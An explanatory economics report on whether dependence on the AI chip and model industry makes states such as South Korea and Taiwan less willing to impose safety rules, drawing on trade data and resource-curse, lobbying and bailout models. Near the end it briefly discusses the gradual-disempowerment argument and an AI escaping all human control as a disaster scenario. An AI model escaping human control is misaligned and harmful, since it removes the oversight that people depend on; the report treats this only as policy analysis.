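# Economic dependence on the AI industry and a state's willingness to restrain it

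## The question, the supply chain and how dependence is measured

Economic dependence on the AI industry is the amount that a state's exports, output, growth, tax revenue or household wealth would lose if that industry shrank. The industry ranges from the makers of chipmaking machines to the companies that train AI models such as ChatGPT. Firms in a few places, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, account for most of it, and their earnings from it have grown greatly since 2023. Over the same period, many researchers and some of the AI companies have called for binding safety limits on AI. Does a government become less willing to impose such limits when its economy depends on the industry, and under what conditions does it impose them anyway?

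South Korea is the clearest case. In October 2026, semiconductors made up $56.44 billion of its $115.28 billion in goods exports, or 49%, according to the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources' *October Exports Top $110 Billion and Trade Surplus Exceeds $40 Billion*. The growth rates in the same release imply a share of about 26% a year earlier. In November the share rose to nearly 52%, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea's AI export boom begins to spread beyond semiconductor makers* (2026). Memory chips for data centers explain most of the change. The central bank found that four memory-related products account for about 77% of the growth in all Korean exports between 2023 and the year to June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026).

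A cap on the computing power used to train AI models might be proposed in Seoul or abroad. If it worked, companies would build fewer data centers and buy less memory, which would shrink Korea's trade surplus, company profits and tax receipts. A Korean government would therefore probably resist. But it might support the cap, either because it judged the danger from AI worse than the economic loss or because scarce chips fetch higher prices. It might also have no say in the decision.

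### From chipmaking machines to AI models

The AI supply chain begins in the Netherlands, where ASML is the only company that makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits onto silicon. Every manufacturer of leading-edge AI chips in Taiwan or Korea needs these machines.

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic in AI. AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* puts Nvidia's share of the market for specialized AI GPUs at more than 90%. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds chips to other firms' designs, manufactures nearly all of these chips and about 90% of the world's leading-edge semiconductors. Companies seeking alternatives to Nvidia mostly rely on TSMC too.

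A GPU needs memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. Two Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, are the leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Park Ji-eun (2026), in *AI가 바꾼 반도체 지도*, describes the supply route mapped by the Bank of Korea. Korean memory goes to Taiwan, where TSMC builds it into Nvidia's chips, and server makers in Taiwan and the United States assemble those chips into modules for data centers. Taiwan's share of Korea's memory-chip exports rose from 6.6% in 2022 to 28.6% in 2025. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron also dominate server making. Henry Storey, writing for the Lowy Institute in 2026, puts Taiwan's share of the world's AI servers at about 90%.

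Most of the finished machines go to American cloud companies, led by Amazon and Microsoft, which own the data centers and rent out computing power. American spending on data centers and their equipment now runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2½% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) by Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* discusses the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that spending will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year.

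The last link in the chain is the model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are some months behind. Until recently, these developers barely registered in economic statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that by mid-2026 the American developers made up a noticeable part of the US software industry's output.

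Most of the money that moves up this chain comes from the capital budgets of a few American companies. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts, "All my AI customers are in the U.S." Trade statistics can hide this. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) reports that two of SK hynix's Korean production sites sent 50% of their memory exports to Taiwan and 41% to China and Hong Kong over the past year, while the United States supplied 69% of the company's revenue. China's share of Korea's AI-related exports fell from 33.3% in 2023 to 26.8% in the year to June 2026, and Taiwan and the United States made up the difference. But much of what goes to Taiwan ends up in America, so Korea's exports are less diverse than they appear. A U.S. rule that cut the cloud companies' orders would lower incomes in Icheon and Hsinchu, whose residents have no vote on it.

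Concentration, meaning how few firms or places supply a product, differs from dependence. The supply of ASML's lithography machines is as concentrated as any, but the Dutch economy has many other industries. A country could also live off a crop that many farmers grow, both there and abroad. Concentration still affects restraint. If one firm supplies the world, limiting that firm causes little leakage, which is the part of a restrained activity that moves to a supplier in another country. A sole supplier also has the market power to raise its price by selling less, and so recover some of what a limit costs it. Memory chips are less secure on both counts. In the Bank of Korea's analysis, which Hong Ji-hee (2026) summarizes in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"*, prices have kept rising even as supply grows, but Chinese manufacturers are entering the market. A Korean limit on memory sales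 would presumably leak more than a Dutch limit on lithography machines.

### Kinds of restraint, and who has the power to impose them

In this report, restraint means a binding limit that a government sets, for safety reasons, on building, selling or using AI. Company promises do not count. The limits can apply to models, chip exports or data centers, and different people bear the cost in each case.

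A rule on AI models might require tests before release or forbid training above a certain scale. The developers would bear the cost first, and chip suppliers would lose sales only if the developers then ordered less hardware, so a testing rule that delays a release by a month may cost SK hynix nothing.

An export control is a law that requires a government license to send certain goods abroad. *Taiwan's Modern Miracle* (Politano, 2026) reports that the United States bars Nvidia from selling its flagship B300 chip to China but permits the weaker H200, on condition that the US government receives 25% of the revenue. Politano thinks the government wants to keep advanced chips for American use and slow down Chinese AI. Safety is at most part of that motive, so some export controls may not count as restraint. Export controls can also cost the seller less than they appear to, because when buyers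 elsewhere are waiting for chips, a ban on one customer affects where the chips go more than how many are sold.

Limits on data centers work through building permits, grid connections and moratoria. Collyns (2026) observes in *Data Centers* that the American construction boom has set off heated opposition. A county that rejects a data center over noise or electricity bills has not restrained AI for safety, but chipmakers lose the same order as they would if safety were the reason.

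Officials in Taiwan, one of the dependent countries, already count foreign restraint of AI as a risk to economic growth. When the Directorate General of Budget, Accounting and Statistics raised its growth forecast in November 2026, it listed two such risks, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). They were wider American export controls on AI and tighter regulation by local governments in response to opposition to data centers. Cardu's *經濟成長率大幅上調* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same forecast, describes the second risk more broadly, as stronger American regulation of AI development. The forecast is not evidence that these risks have changed any policy.

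A government's willingness to restrain the AI industry is also different from its legal power to do so, and the two are easy to confuse when one looks only at what governments have done. The B300 is made in Taiwan, but the US government decides whether a Chinese company may buy it. South Korea could require licenses for its memory exports, but it could not order a laboratory in San Francisco to stop a training run. If South Korea never limits the largest training runs, that is little evidence about its willingness, since those runs take place elsewhere. In the United States, the federal government has power over exports, while states and localities hold much of the power over land and buildings. A test of whether dependence weakens willingness therefore needs cases where the government could have acted.

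### Three older bodies of evidence

Only a few years of such cases exist for AI. Governments have depended on other industries for much longer, and three groups of researchers have studied what happened.

The resource curse is the disputed finding that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth or worse government. Much of the argument concerns rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource or a firm in production. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents rather than from taxing its population's work.

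"Too big to fail" describes a firm, usually a bank, whose collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it. The question for AI is whether governments regulate such a firm leniently before anything has gone wrong.

A national champion is a firm that a government favors because it believes the country's industrial strength depends on it. The government may subsidize the firm, give it diplomatic help or enforce regulations against it leniently. TSMC and Samsung are obvious candidates, as are several American AI companies.

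### Measures of dependence

Dependence concerns a loss that has not happened, so most of the numbers in circulation are stand-ins for it.

The most common measure is the industry's share of exports, because customs offices publish it within days of the end of the month. Chips made up about 43% of Korea's exports over the first ten months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea’s Exports Cross $1 Trillion as Chip Shipments Surge* (2026). This was lower than the October figure because the boom accelerated during the year. Taiwan's share depends on which products are counted. Semiconductors were about 40% of exports in 2025. According to AmCham Taiwan, all information and communications technology, including chips, made up 74%, the largest share on record. Storey puts AI-type hardware at around 80%, up from half before the pandemic. None of these categories matches AI exactly. Chips also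 go into cars and phones, and TSMC earned 55% of its 2025 sales from AI and other high-performance computing. Counting only chips, however, leaves out servers.

An industry's value added is what its output sells for, minus what it paid other firms for inputs. The value added of all industries sums to GDP, so an industry's share of GDP is the cleaner measure of its weight. Lee Do-hoon (2026), in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'*, reports from central bank data that the Korean industry group that includes computers, electronics, optical goods and semiconductors averaged 7.5% of nominal GDP from 2022 to 2025 and reached 20.7% in the first half of 2026. I know of few peacetime changes of that size in a large economy's makeup.

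 For Taiwan the nearest figure is Politano's for all manufacturing, nearly 40% of the economy in early 2026, which is at best a ceiling.

Contribution to growth is the part of a year's increase in GDP that comes from the industry. Statistics offices seldom publish it for AI, so people often quote the growth of the whole economy instead. Taiwan's official forecast for 2026 is 13.28%, which would be its fastest growth since 1978. The same office forecast less than 8% early in the year and 11.05% in August. The Bank of Korea expects growth of 3.9% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027. According to Lee Hyo-jin's *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (2026), the bank has never before raised a next-year forecast by so much. In Taiwan, at least, the link to AI is fairly direct, since Politano finds that net exports drove the vast majority of the boom. For the Netherlands, Eurostat's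 *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026) gives growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, but that figure doesn't show how much ASML contributed.

Tax revenue may matter most to a finance ministry, but it is the hardest measure to attribute to AI. Samsung, for example, pays corporate tax on phones and televisions as well as memory. The US government's cut of H200 sales is unusual because it gives the government a direct and visible stake in each chip sold.

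Finally, Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the stock market value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

The table gives the latest figures but omits tax revenue. For the United States, it shows Furman's estimate of AI's effect on GDP instead of the growth of the whole economy. An empty cell does not mean zero.

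| Measure | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands | United States | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exports | Chips about 40%; all information technology 74% (2025) | Chips 49% (October 2026); nearly 52% (November) | | | AmCham Taiwan; Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources; Korea Pro |
| Value added as a share of GDP | | Computers, electronics and optical goods, with chips: 20.7% (first half of 2026) | | | Lee Do-hoon |
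| Growth of the whole economy | 13.28% (2026 forecast) | 3.9% (2026 forecast) | 2.1% (year to third quarter of 2026) | | EconoTimes; Lee Hyo-jin; Eurostat |
| Modeled effect on GDP | | Growth 0.9 points lower in 2028 if the chip market turns down | | GDP 0.3% higher from data centers; 0.6% with stock gains | Hong; Furman |
| Share of the rise in stock-market value | | | | Seven firms: about two-fifths (since late 2022) | Furman |

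### Why the measures disagree

Export figures include the value of imported parts. If a Korean factory imports $40 of parts and sells the finished chip abroad for $100, customs records $100 of exports but Korea's GDP goes up by only $60. *반도체 '집중형 호황'* (Hong, 2026) covers a Bank of Korea report of November 30, 2026, which found that the domestic share of the Korean semiconductor industry's inputs fell from 54.5% in 2020 to 40.8% in 2024. Every 100 won of AI-related exports creates 18.2 won of value added at other Korean firms, compared with an average of 34.0 won for the country's five main export industries. Taiwan does more of the work domestically. A researcher at the bank explained that Korea is strong in memory, whereas Taiwan has chip design, fabrication, packaging and testing, and so can supply its own exporters.

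Price changes also make the measures differ. In October 2026 the volume of Korean exports was 43.9% higher than a year earlier, but their value was 107.6% higher, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's export volume surges at record pace in October* (2026). Dividing the growth in value by the growth in volume (2.076 / 1.439) gives an average price rise of about 44%. The same calculation for imports gives about 19%. Korea could therefore buy about 21% more imports with each unit of exports, which agrees with the bank's terms of trade index.

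Real GDP, the figure behind headline growth rates, holds prices constant, so it leaves out most of that windfall. This is how Korea's electronics sector could nearly triple its share of nominal GDP in a year when the economy grew by only 3.9%. Much of the windfall is rent, as the oil literature uses the term, because the factories would have kept running at lower prices. It can also vanish quickly. *韩国AI相关出口额3年激增约305%* (Pan Yinru, 2026) reports that the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, a state research body, calls the export boom price-driven and warns of a sharp fall if the chip market turns.

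For the United States the imports are on the other side of the ledger. The textbook identity is

GDP = C + I + G + X − M,

where C is household consumption, I investment, G government purchases, X exports and M imports. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, I rises by $100, M rises by $100 and GDP stays where it was. Furman put the data-center boom through FRB/US, the large model of the economy that the Federal Reserve uses. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. He assumed an import share of 90% for computers and only 10% for construction, or about 75% overall. The buildout on its own had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Storey's article, by contrast, has AI supplying more than half of current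 US growth. A gap that wide is what one would expect if the larger figure leaves the imports in.

So the same server appears as an export in Taiwan's accounts and as almost nothing in American GDP. The United States still has more to lose than that suggests. Furman's estimate doubles, to about 0.6% of GDP, when he includes the extra household spending that comes from rising AI share prices. If the buildout stopped and the share gains disappeared, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. But *What If?*, the page that documents Furman's simulations, warns that FRB/US tends to produce small effects, partly because its parameters come from calm periods, and that it handles the financial system poorly, faults that would matter in a crash.

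A country can therefore depend on the AI industry through stock-market wealth even when it does not through output. New restraints also affect share prices sooner than output. A factory keeps filling old orders for months after a new law passes, but share prices can fall as soon as a committee publishes a draft, and voters with retirement accounts see the loss the same day.

The Bank of Korea has come closest to measuring dependence as defined, by estimating what would happen if the industry shrank. Its scenario combines delayed AI investment, tighter finance and more supply from China. Memory prices are 15% below the baseline in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028. Growth is 3.4% instead of 4.1% in the first year and 2.1% instead of 3.0% in the second, which leaves output about 1.5% below the baseline. Exports still come to around $900 billion in 2028. These losses are smaller than the export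 share would suggest, though real GDP again leaves out the income lost to lower chip prices. The scenario describes a market downturn, whereas a safety rule might cut volumes while keeping prices up.

Korea depends on semiconductors much less for jobs than for profits. Samsung and SK hynix earned 81% of the increase in Korean listed companies' operating profits in the first three quarters of 2026. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, their combined sales more than tripled, but their workforce grew by only 6%, from 156,000 to 165,000. Semiconductors account for 64.9% of the value added generated by Korea's AI-related exports but only 16.6% of the employment. A limit on AI chips would therefore put few Korean voters out of work, even if the treasury and the two companies' shareholders lost a great deal. The government has noticed the imbalance. After the November trade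 figures, the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, promised to look for sources of growth beyond semiconductors, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026).

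## What formal models predict

Losses like Korea's would put a government off a safety rule only if they outweighed what the rule achieved. Economists and political scientists have built several models of governments that live off one industry, though few of them concern AI. A simpler model makes a useful starting point. In it, a government adopts a rule if the expected harm that the rule prevents at home exceeds the income that the country gives up:

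q × D > c × s

Here q is the fall in the yearly chance of a disaster, D is the cost of the disaster as a share of GDP, c is the fraction of the AI sector's income that the rule removes, and s is the sector's share of GDP.

### Weighing income against risk

A hypothetical rule would cut the AI industry's income by 10% and lower the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would destroy buildings and equipment and depress production for years, costing 150% of GDP in total. The rule is therefore worth 1% of 150%, or 1.5% of GDP a year. A state that earns 20% of its GDP from the industry would lose 2% of GDP and refuse the rule, while one that earns 5% would lose 0.5% and accept it. A state would break even if it earned 15% of its GDP from the industry.

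These numbers are illustrative, but on them South Korea would have changed sides within a year. The industry group that includes chips averaged 7.5% of Korean GDP from 2022 to 2025, when the rule would have cost 0.75% of GDP. At the 20.7% of early 2026, it would cost about 2.1%. Neither the danger nor anyone's opinion of it had to change. (The group also contains goods unrelated to AI, and high memory prices explain much of the jump, so the true switch would be less clear-cut.)

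The break-even share is proportional to both q, the reduction in the chance of disaster, and D, the disaster's cost. If the rule lowers the chance of disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point, the break-even share is 1.5%, and any country with a sizable chip industry refuses. If the disaster would cost fifty years of GDP, the original rule is worth half of GDP every year, and no country refuses. Dependence therefore determines the decision only when the danger is moderate or ministers believe it is. Since informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI disaster differ by far more than a factor of ten, a dependent government can usually find a respectable estimate that supports refusal.

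The table changes one assumption at a time and shows what three states would do.

| Change to the basic case | Break-even share | State earning 5% | State earning 10% | State earning 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Ministers count the sector's income twice | 7.5% | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Half the restrained activity moves abroad | 7.5% | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
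| Four-fifths of the harm falls on foreigners | 3% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A 10% cut in sales raises the price by 12% | None | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Ministers might count the sector's income twice because its taxes pay for their programs or its owners pay for their campaigns. In the state that earns 10% of its GDP from the sector, the rule costs 1% of GDP, but ministers count it as 2% and turn down a benefit of 1.5%. When the sector's share is between 7.5% and 15%, such a government refuses a rule that would leave its country better off. Above 15%, a government that counts the income once also refuses, so a refusal alone doesn't show that the industry has captured the government.

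Leakage reduces the benefit of restraint. If half the activity moves to a foreign supplier that takes the same risks, the chance of disaster falls by only half a percentage point, but the state still loses the domestic income. Combined with double counting, this lowers the break-even share to 3.75%, so even the state that earns 5% from AI refuses to restrain it.

How much activity a rule drives abroad depends on whether it applies where companies operate or where their customers are. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text by which developers bill for the use of their models. It argues that a company can escape a tax on its profits by running its models in a low-tax country, but not a tax based on where the customer is. The same reasoning applies to safety rules. If Korea required tests for every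 model sold there, the requirement would bind a developer in San Francisco too, but if it covered only models trained in Korea, developers would train elsewhere.

When four-fifths of the harm falls on foreigners, the rule's domestic benefit is only 0.3% of GDP. The state that earns 5% of its GDP from the sector would lose 0.5%, so it refuses, even though foreigners would gain the equivalent of 1.2% of its GDP. Foreigners could compensate the state for its net loss of 0.2% and still gain far more than they paid. Without such a payment, or a threat, the small exporter has no selfish reason to adopt the rule. A small country faces the same problem with any disaster that spreads worldwide, because most of the harm falls abroad.

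### When selling less pays

Market power can remove the conflict between income and safety. If a limit on chip sales cuts them by 10% and raises the price by 12%, revenue becomes 0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008 times what it was, a gain of 0.8%. Profit rises by more, because making fewer chips also lowers production costs. A government would want this limit even if AI were perfectly safe, and OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, limits output for the same reason.

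A sole seller that could earn more by selling less would already have done so. The example therefore fits an industry with a few rivals, such as memory chips, where each company would gain if the others sold less and a government quota could make them all do so. For a sole seller that already charges the most profitable price, a limit lowers profit only slightly. With a straight-line demand curve and negligible production costs, a 10% cut in sales lowers profit by 1%. A state that earned 20% of GDP from such a company would give up 0.2% of GDP for a benefit of 1.5%.

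All this applies to limits on supply. A limit on use, such as a foreign cap on the computing power used in a training run, makes customers want fewer chips at any price. If sales fall by 10% and the price falls by 12%, revenue drops by about 21%. The same government could sensibly favor a quota on chips and oppose a cap on training runs, even if both made AI equally safe.

They may not. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers race to build a system and divide the computing power they buy between performance and safety. The model assumes

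safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × (performance)^−θ

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

so α and β measure how well each kind of work responds to more computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as systems improve. When the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

In the model, a developer's safety level is the odds against it causing a disaster. If α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise makes the developer halve both uses of computing, its safety level rises by about 19% when θ is 1.5. When θ is 0.5, the level falls by about 16%, because the loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of having a weaker system to secure. A chip exporter could therefore profit from a quota that made a disaster more likely, and nobody has measured θ well enough to rule this out.

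Jensen and colleagues also find that a supplier can bring the risk as low as it likes by giving one developer a large enough discount. That developer no longer has to race, so it can be careful. But a small discount may raise the risk, since it can intensify the race without ending it.

### Politicians who may lose office

So far, this section has treated the government as a single person with a long life, but real ministers face elections. *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2005; published in a journal in 2006) builds a model of oil politics around that fact. *Political foundations of the resource curse: A simplification and a comment* (2013), by the same economists, sets out the equations more simply.

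An incumbent decides how much oil to extract before an election, e, and how many voters to put on the public payroll, G. Extracting more now leaves less, R(e), for later. Oil sells for p₁ before the election and p₂ after it, and each public employee costs W per period. The chance of re-election, Π, rises with the number of public employees. The incumbent keeps whatever is left over and maximizes

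p₁e − WG + Π(G) × [p₂R(e) − WG].

The country as a whole would do best by maximizing p₁e + p₂R(e), but a politician multiplies the second-period term by Π, the probability of re-election. A politician with a 60% chance of re-election values a dollar's worth of oil left in the ground at 60 cents, and therefore pumps too much.

A safety rule imposes its cost now and brings much of its benefit later, as leaving oil in the ground does. If the whole benefit in the worked example came after the election, a minister with a 60% chance of staying in office would value it at 0.9% of GDP instead of 1.5%, and the break-even share would fall from 15% to 9%.

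In the model, a lasting boom makes the incumbent more patient. Office becomes more valuable, so the incumbent hires more supporters, becomes more likely to win and cares more about the future. If the chance of winning rose to 80%, the break-even share would recover to 12%. The boom still does damage, because people leave productive private jobs for public ones that exist to win votes. Whether the country ends up richer depends on its institutions, especially on how easily a politician can buy votes with jobs. A temporary boom makes the incumbent less patient. The incumbent sells as much as possible while the price is high, which leaves less to gain from staying in office.

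*Power Struggles and the Natural Resource Curse* (Caselli, 2005) reaches the opposite conclusion about patience. In its model, resource wealth provokes struggles for power, so the ruling group expects a shorter time in office and invests less in the country's long-term development. The two models differ on whether greater wealth makes the ruling group more secure or attracts more challengers. Caselli's assumption seems more accurate for a democracy with close elections, since a South Korean president, for example, cannot hire enough voters to guarantee the result.

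Neither model transfers fully to chips. Oil sold in one year cannot be sold in the next, but a memory factory can sell chips in both. Oil revenue in these models also goes directly to the government, whereas most chip profits go to shareholders. In 2013, Robinson and colleagues acknowledged an error in the patronage mechanism. Their original paper had applied the cost of being fired to people who had never been hired. Correcting this undermines the original explanation of why voters believe a politician's promise of a lasting job. A simpler version of the model keeps the results by assuming that public jobs win votes.

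### Institutions that reward grabbing

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), model entrepreneurs rather than politicians. Each entrepreneur can either run a business or become a full-time "grabber" who tries to capture resource rents. The paper's measure of institutional quality, λ, is the rent a producer receives for each dollar a grabber receives. When λ is 0, grabbers take all the rent. When λ reaches 1, everyone gets the same share, so nobody gains by giving up production.

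Everyone produces if λ is at least

λ* = R / (R + Nπ),

where R is total rent and Nπ is the total profit from production when all N entrepreneurs produce. If rents equal those profits, the threshold is 0.5. If rents are three times as large, it is 0.75. The same courts and civil service that coped with a modest industry may therefore fail to cope with a large one. Below the threshold, extra rent actually makes the country poorer, because producers are one another's customers and each one who leaves makes production less profitable for the rest.

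The three economists tested the idea with data on growth in 87 countries from 1965 to 1990 and an index of institutional quality that runs from 0 to 1. They estimated the effect of resource exports on growth as −14.34 + 15.40 × quality. For a country at the midpoint of the index, an increase in resource exports equal to 10% of national income was associated with growth about 0.7 percentage points slower per year. The effect disappeared at a quality of 0.93, which 15 of the 87 countries reached.

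This evidence is about growth and does not directly concern safety rules. The AI counterpart of grabbing would be companies competing for exemptions, licenses and subsidies, and the threshold is a reasonable guide to what could go wrong in that competition. The article lists Korea and Taiwan among the successful economies that had few resources to fight over. Their institutions have much less experience with rents as large as today's.

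### Lobbying and withheld investment

How heavily do politicians really weigh an industry's income? In Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, which became a journal article in 1994, they care about both the welfare of voters and the contributions they collect from industries. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, restate the model so that β is the weight on welfare and 1 − β the weight on contributions. The resulting tariff, t, follows

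t / (1 + t) = [(I − a) / (β/(1 − β) + a)] × (z / e).

I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 otherwise, a is the share of the population that belongs to any lobby, z is the industry's output divided by competing imports, and e measures how strongly imports respond to price. A larger industry with a lobby gets more protection because its owners gain more from each price increase. If everybody belongs to a lobby, protection disappears because the lobbies' combined interests are then the same as the public's.

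In the bargain between government and lobbies, a dollar earned by a lobby's members has a weight of 1 and a dollar earned by anyone else has a weight of β. Counting the sector's income double, as in the worked example, would therefore require a β of 0.5. Goldberg and Maggi used 1983 data on American trade barriers to estimate β at 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 0.99). At that value, ministers would overweight the sector's income by only 2%, and the break-even share would move from 15% to 14.7%.

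That estimate is a serious problem for anyone who blames weak AI rules mainly on campaign money. It isn't conclusive, because it covers one country, one year and one kind of policy, and ministers have reasons besides contributions to favor an industry. Goldberg and Maggi found that an industry's size as an employer and its unemployment rate seemed to affect protection, although a formal test did not require adding them to the model.

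In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that market societies automatically punish governments for policies that business dislikes. Companies decide for themselves whether to invest. If a new rule makes investment less attractive, some of them invest less, jobs disappear and voters blame the government. This requires no payment or threat, or even an intention to influence policy. Ministers learn to anticipate the punishment and avoid proposing such rules.

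Companies' influence is hard to detect when the threat of losing investment keeps a rule from being proposed, because there are no lobbying records. The threat also depends on future investment. TSMC cannot move an existing factory, but it can choose where to build the next one, so the threat should be strongest when companies are planning new plants, as they are now. In Korea, where the chip industry employs few people, lost investment would hurt tax receipts and share prices more than employment.

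### Threats that a government cannot keep

A government may pass a strict rule in good faith and later find it too damaging to enforce. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, Farhi and Tirole (2012) analyze this problem for banks that borrow short-term to make long-term investments. In a credit crisis, these banks cannot renew their loans. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but a cut affects the whole economy and does about the same harm however many banks are in trouble.

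Suppose those costs come to 2% of GDP, and each failed bank costs the economy 0.5%. If one bank is in trouble, the central bank lets it fail. If six are in trouble, letting them fail would cost 3%, so it cuts rates and rescues them all. A bank that expects this has a reason to take the same risks as its competitors, because it will be rescued only if enough of them are in trouble too. A careful bank earns less in good years and gets little from the rescue. In the model, banks even choose investments that will go wrong at the same time.

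Splitting large banks into small ones does not prevent a bailout in this model, because the government would still have to rescue a hundred small banks with the same exposure all at once. Farhi and Tirole recommend limiting short-term debt in advance and concentrating the limit on the institutions the government would be most tempted to save. They add that central banks, which economists usually want to protect from politicians, also need independence from the financial industry.

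Enforcement of AI rules could fail in the same way. If a law forbids the sale of untested models and one small developer skips the tests, the regulator can take its product off the market. If all the large developers skip them, enforcement would halt much of the industry and the businesses that rely on its models, so the regulator extends the deadline. Every developer can foresee this, so none wants to be the only one that spent a year on testing.

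Economic dependence affects enforcement even when it did not influence the law. Legislators can write strict requirements while the cost is distant, but an official who must fine or close a company faces the loss of income immediately. Large companies should therefore benefit mainly through waivers, delays and small penalties.

### States that no longer need their citizens

In 2025, two versions of the rentier-state argument applied to AI gained attention. Proponents of one, the "intelligence curse," compare human-level AI to oil because it takes a lot of capital to produce, a few companies and states control it, and it brings in money without much help from the population. Governments educate people and build infrastructure partly because productive citizens pay taxes. Once AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, they argue, that reason disappears and governments stop investing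 in people.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about the state as part of a broader case that people could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover. They distinguish citizens' explicit control over a government, such as voting, from the implicit control that comes from its need for their taxes, labor and military service. They suspect the implicit kind may matter more. If revenue from AI profits replaced taxes on wages, elections could continue while politicians had less and less reason to respond to voters.

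A formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood, which Irwin and colleagues reproduce, gives a sense of the scale. If capital receives a share α of national income, the most that a government can raise by taxing labor, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where ε measures how much the taxable income from work shrinks when the tax rises. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income, roughly their share in the United States today. It falls to 18% if their share drops to 20%.

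Critics of the intelligence curse question the comparison with oil. Norway takes a large part of its public revenue from petroleum and still answers to its voters. The usual reply is that Norway had a stable democracy before it found oil, but Norway and Congo differ in so many ways that comparing the two can't prove that institutions made the difference. Critics also object that an AI that can do every job can design weapons too, so people may face a catastrophe well before their governments have had time to neglect them. Proponents answer that people with no economic value are also easier to bypass through lobbying, or to stage a coup against.

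Even if the argument is right, it concerns the neglect of citizens, and a ruler who neglects schools may still be afraid of an AI disaster. To get from one to the other, one has to add an assumption about who suffers. Let the harm in the worked example consist of 20% of GDP that falls on the government and its revenue and 130% that falls on ordinary citizens, and let v be the weight that ministers give to citizens. The rule is then worth

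q × (20% + v × 130%).

With v at 1, this is the original 1.5% of GDP. With v at 0.2, it is 0.46%, and the break-even share falls from 15% to 4.6%. So the curse leads rulers to neglect safety when a disaster would mostly spare them and the data centers that fund them. Fraud, pollution and an epidemic in the poorer districts might be disasters of this kind. An AI that escaped all human control would not be, because the rulers would lose everything too, so the argument is weakest for the disaster that many of its proponents worry about most.

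Token taxes, one proposed remedy, can also create a new dependence on AI. Irwin and colleagues propose them partly to protect public revenue and keep governments responsive to citizens, and give the example of a 10% tax on the price of each token. A government that came to rely on this revenue would lose some of it whenever a safety rule reduced the use of AI.

### Customers who pay for safety

Safety does not always cost the industry money, although most of these models assume it does. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI system to several competing businesses. If the system gives a travel agency's customer bad legal advice, for example, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the penalty. The agency will therefore pay more for a safer system, which gives the supplier a reason to make one even if nobody holds the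 supplier responsible for accidents.

Each agency's cost of serving a customer is

a + b / (safety investment)^β,

so extra safety work always helps, but by less and less. Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained system, and b and β (a different β from the one in the lobbying model) set how much accidents cost and how fast training reduces them. The supplier and each agency bargain over the fee, and the supplier's bargaining power, φ, determines how much of the gain from a safer system it can collect. Since it pays the full cost of its own safety work and collects only part of the gain, it may do too little. In one version, with subscription fees and agencies that also invest in safety, a supplier that captures half the gain does roughly a quarter of the safety work that would maximize the industry's total profit. (This assumes that the effectiveness of its safety data for the agencies'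 tasks grows with the square root of the amount.)

A moderate legal safety minimum can then raise the whole industry's profits. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more safety, but they cannot arrange it because they bargain over fees separately. Regulation provides it instead. A government that depended on such an industry would have a financial reason to regulate. If the minimum is too strict, however, profits fall, adoption may slow and the supplier may leave the market.

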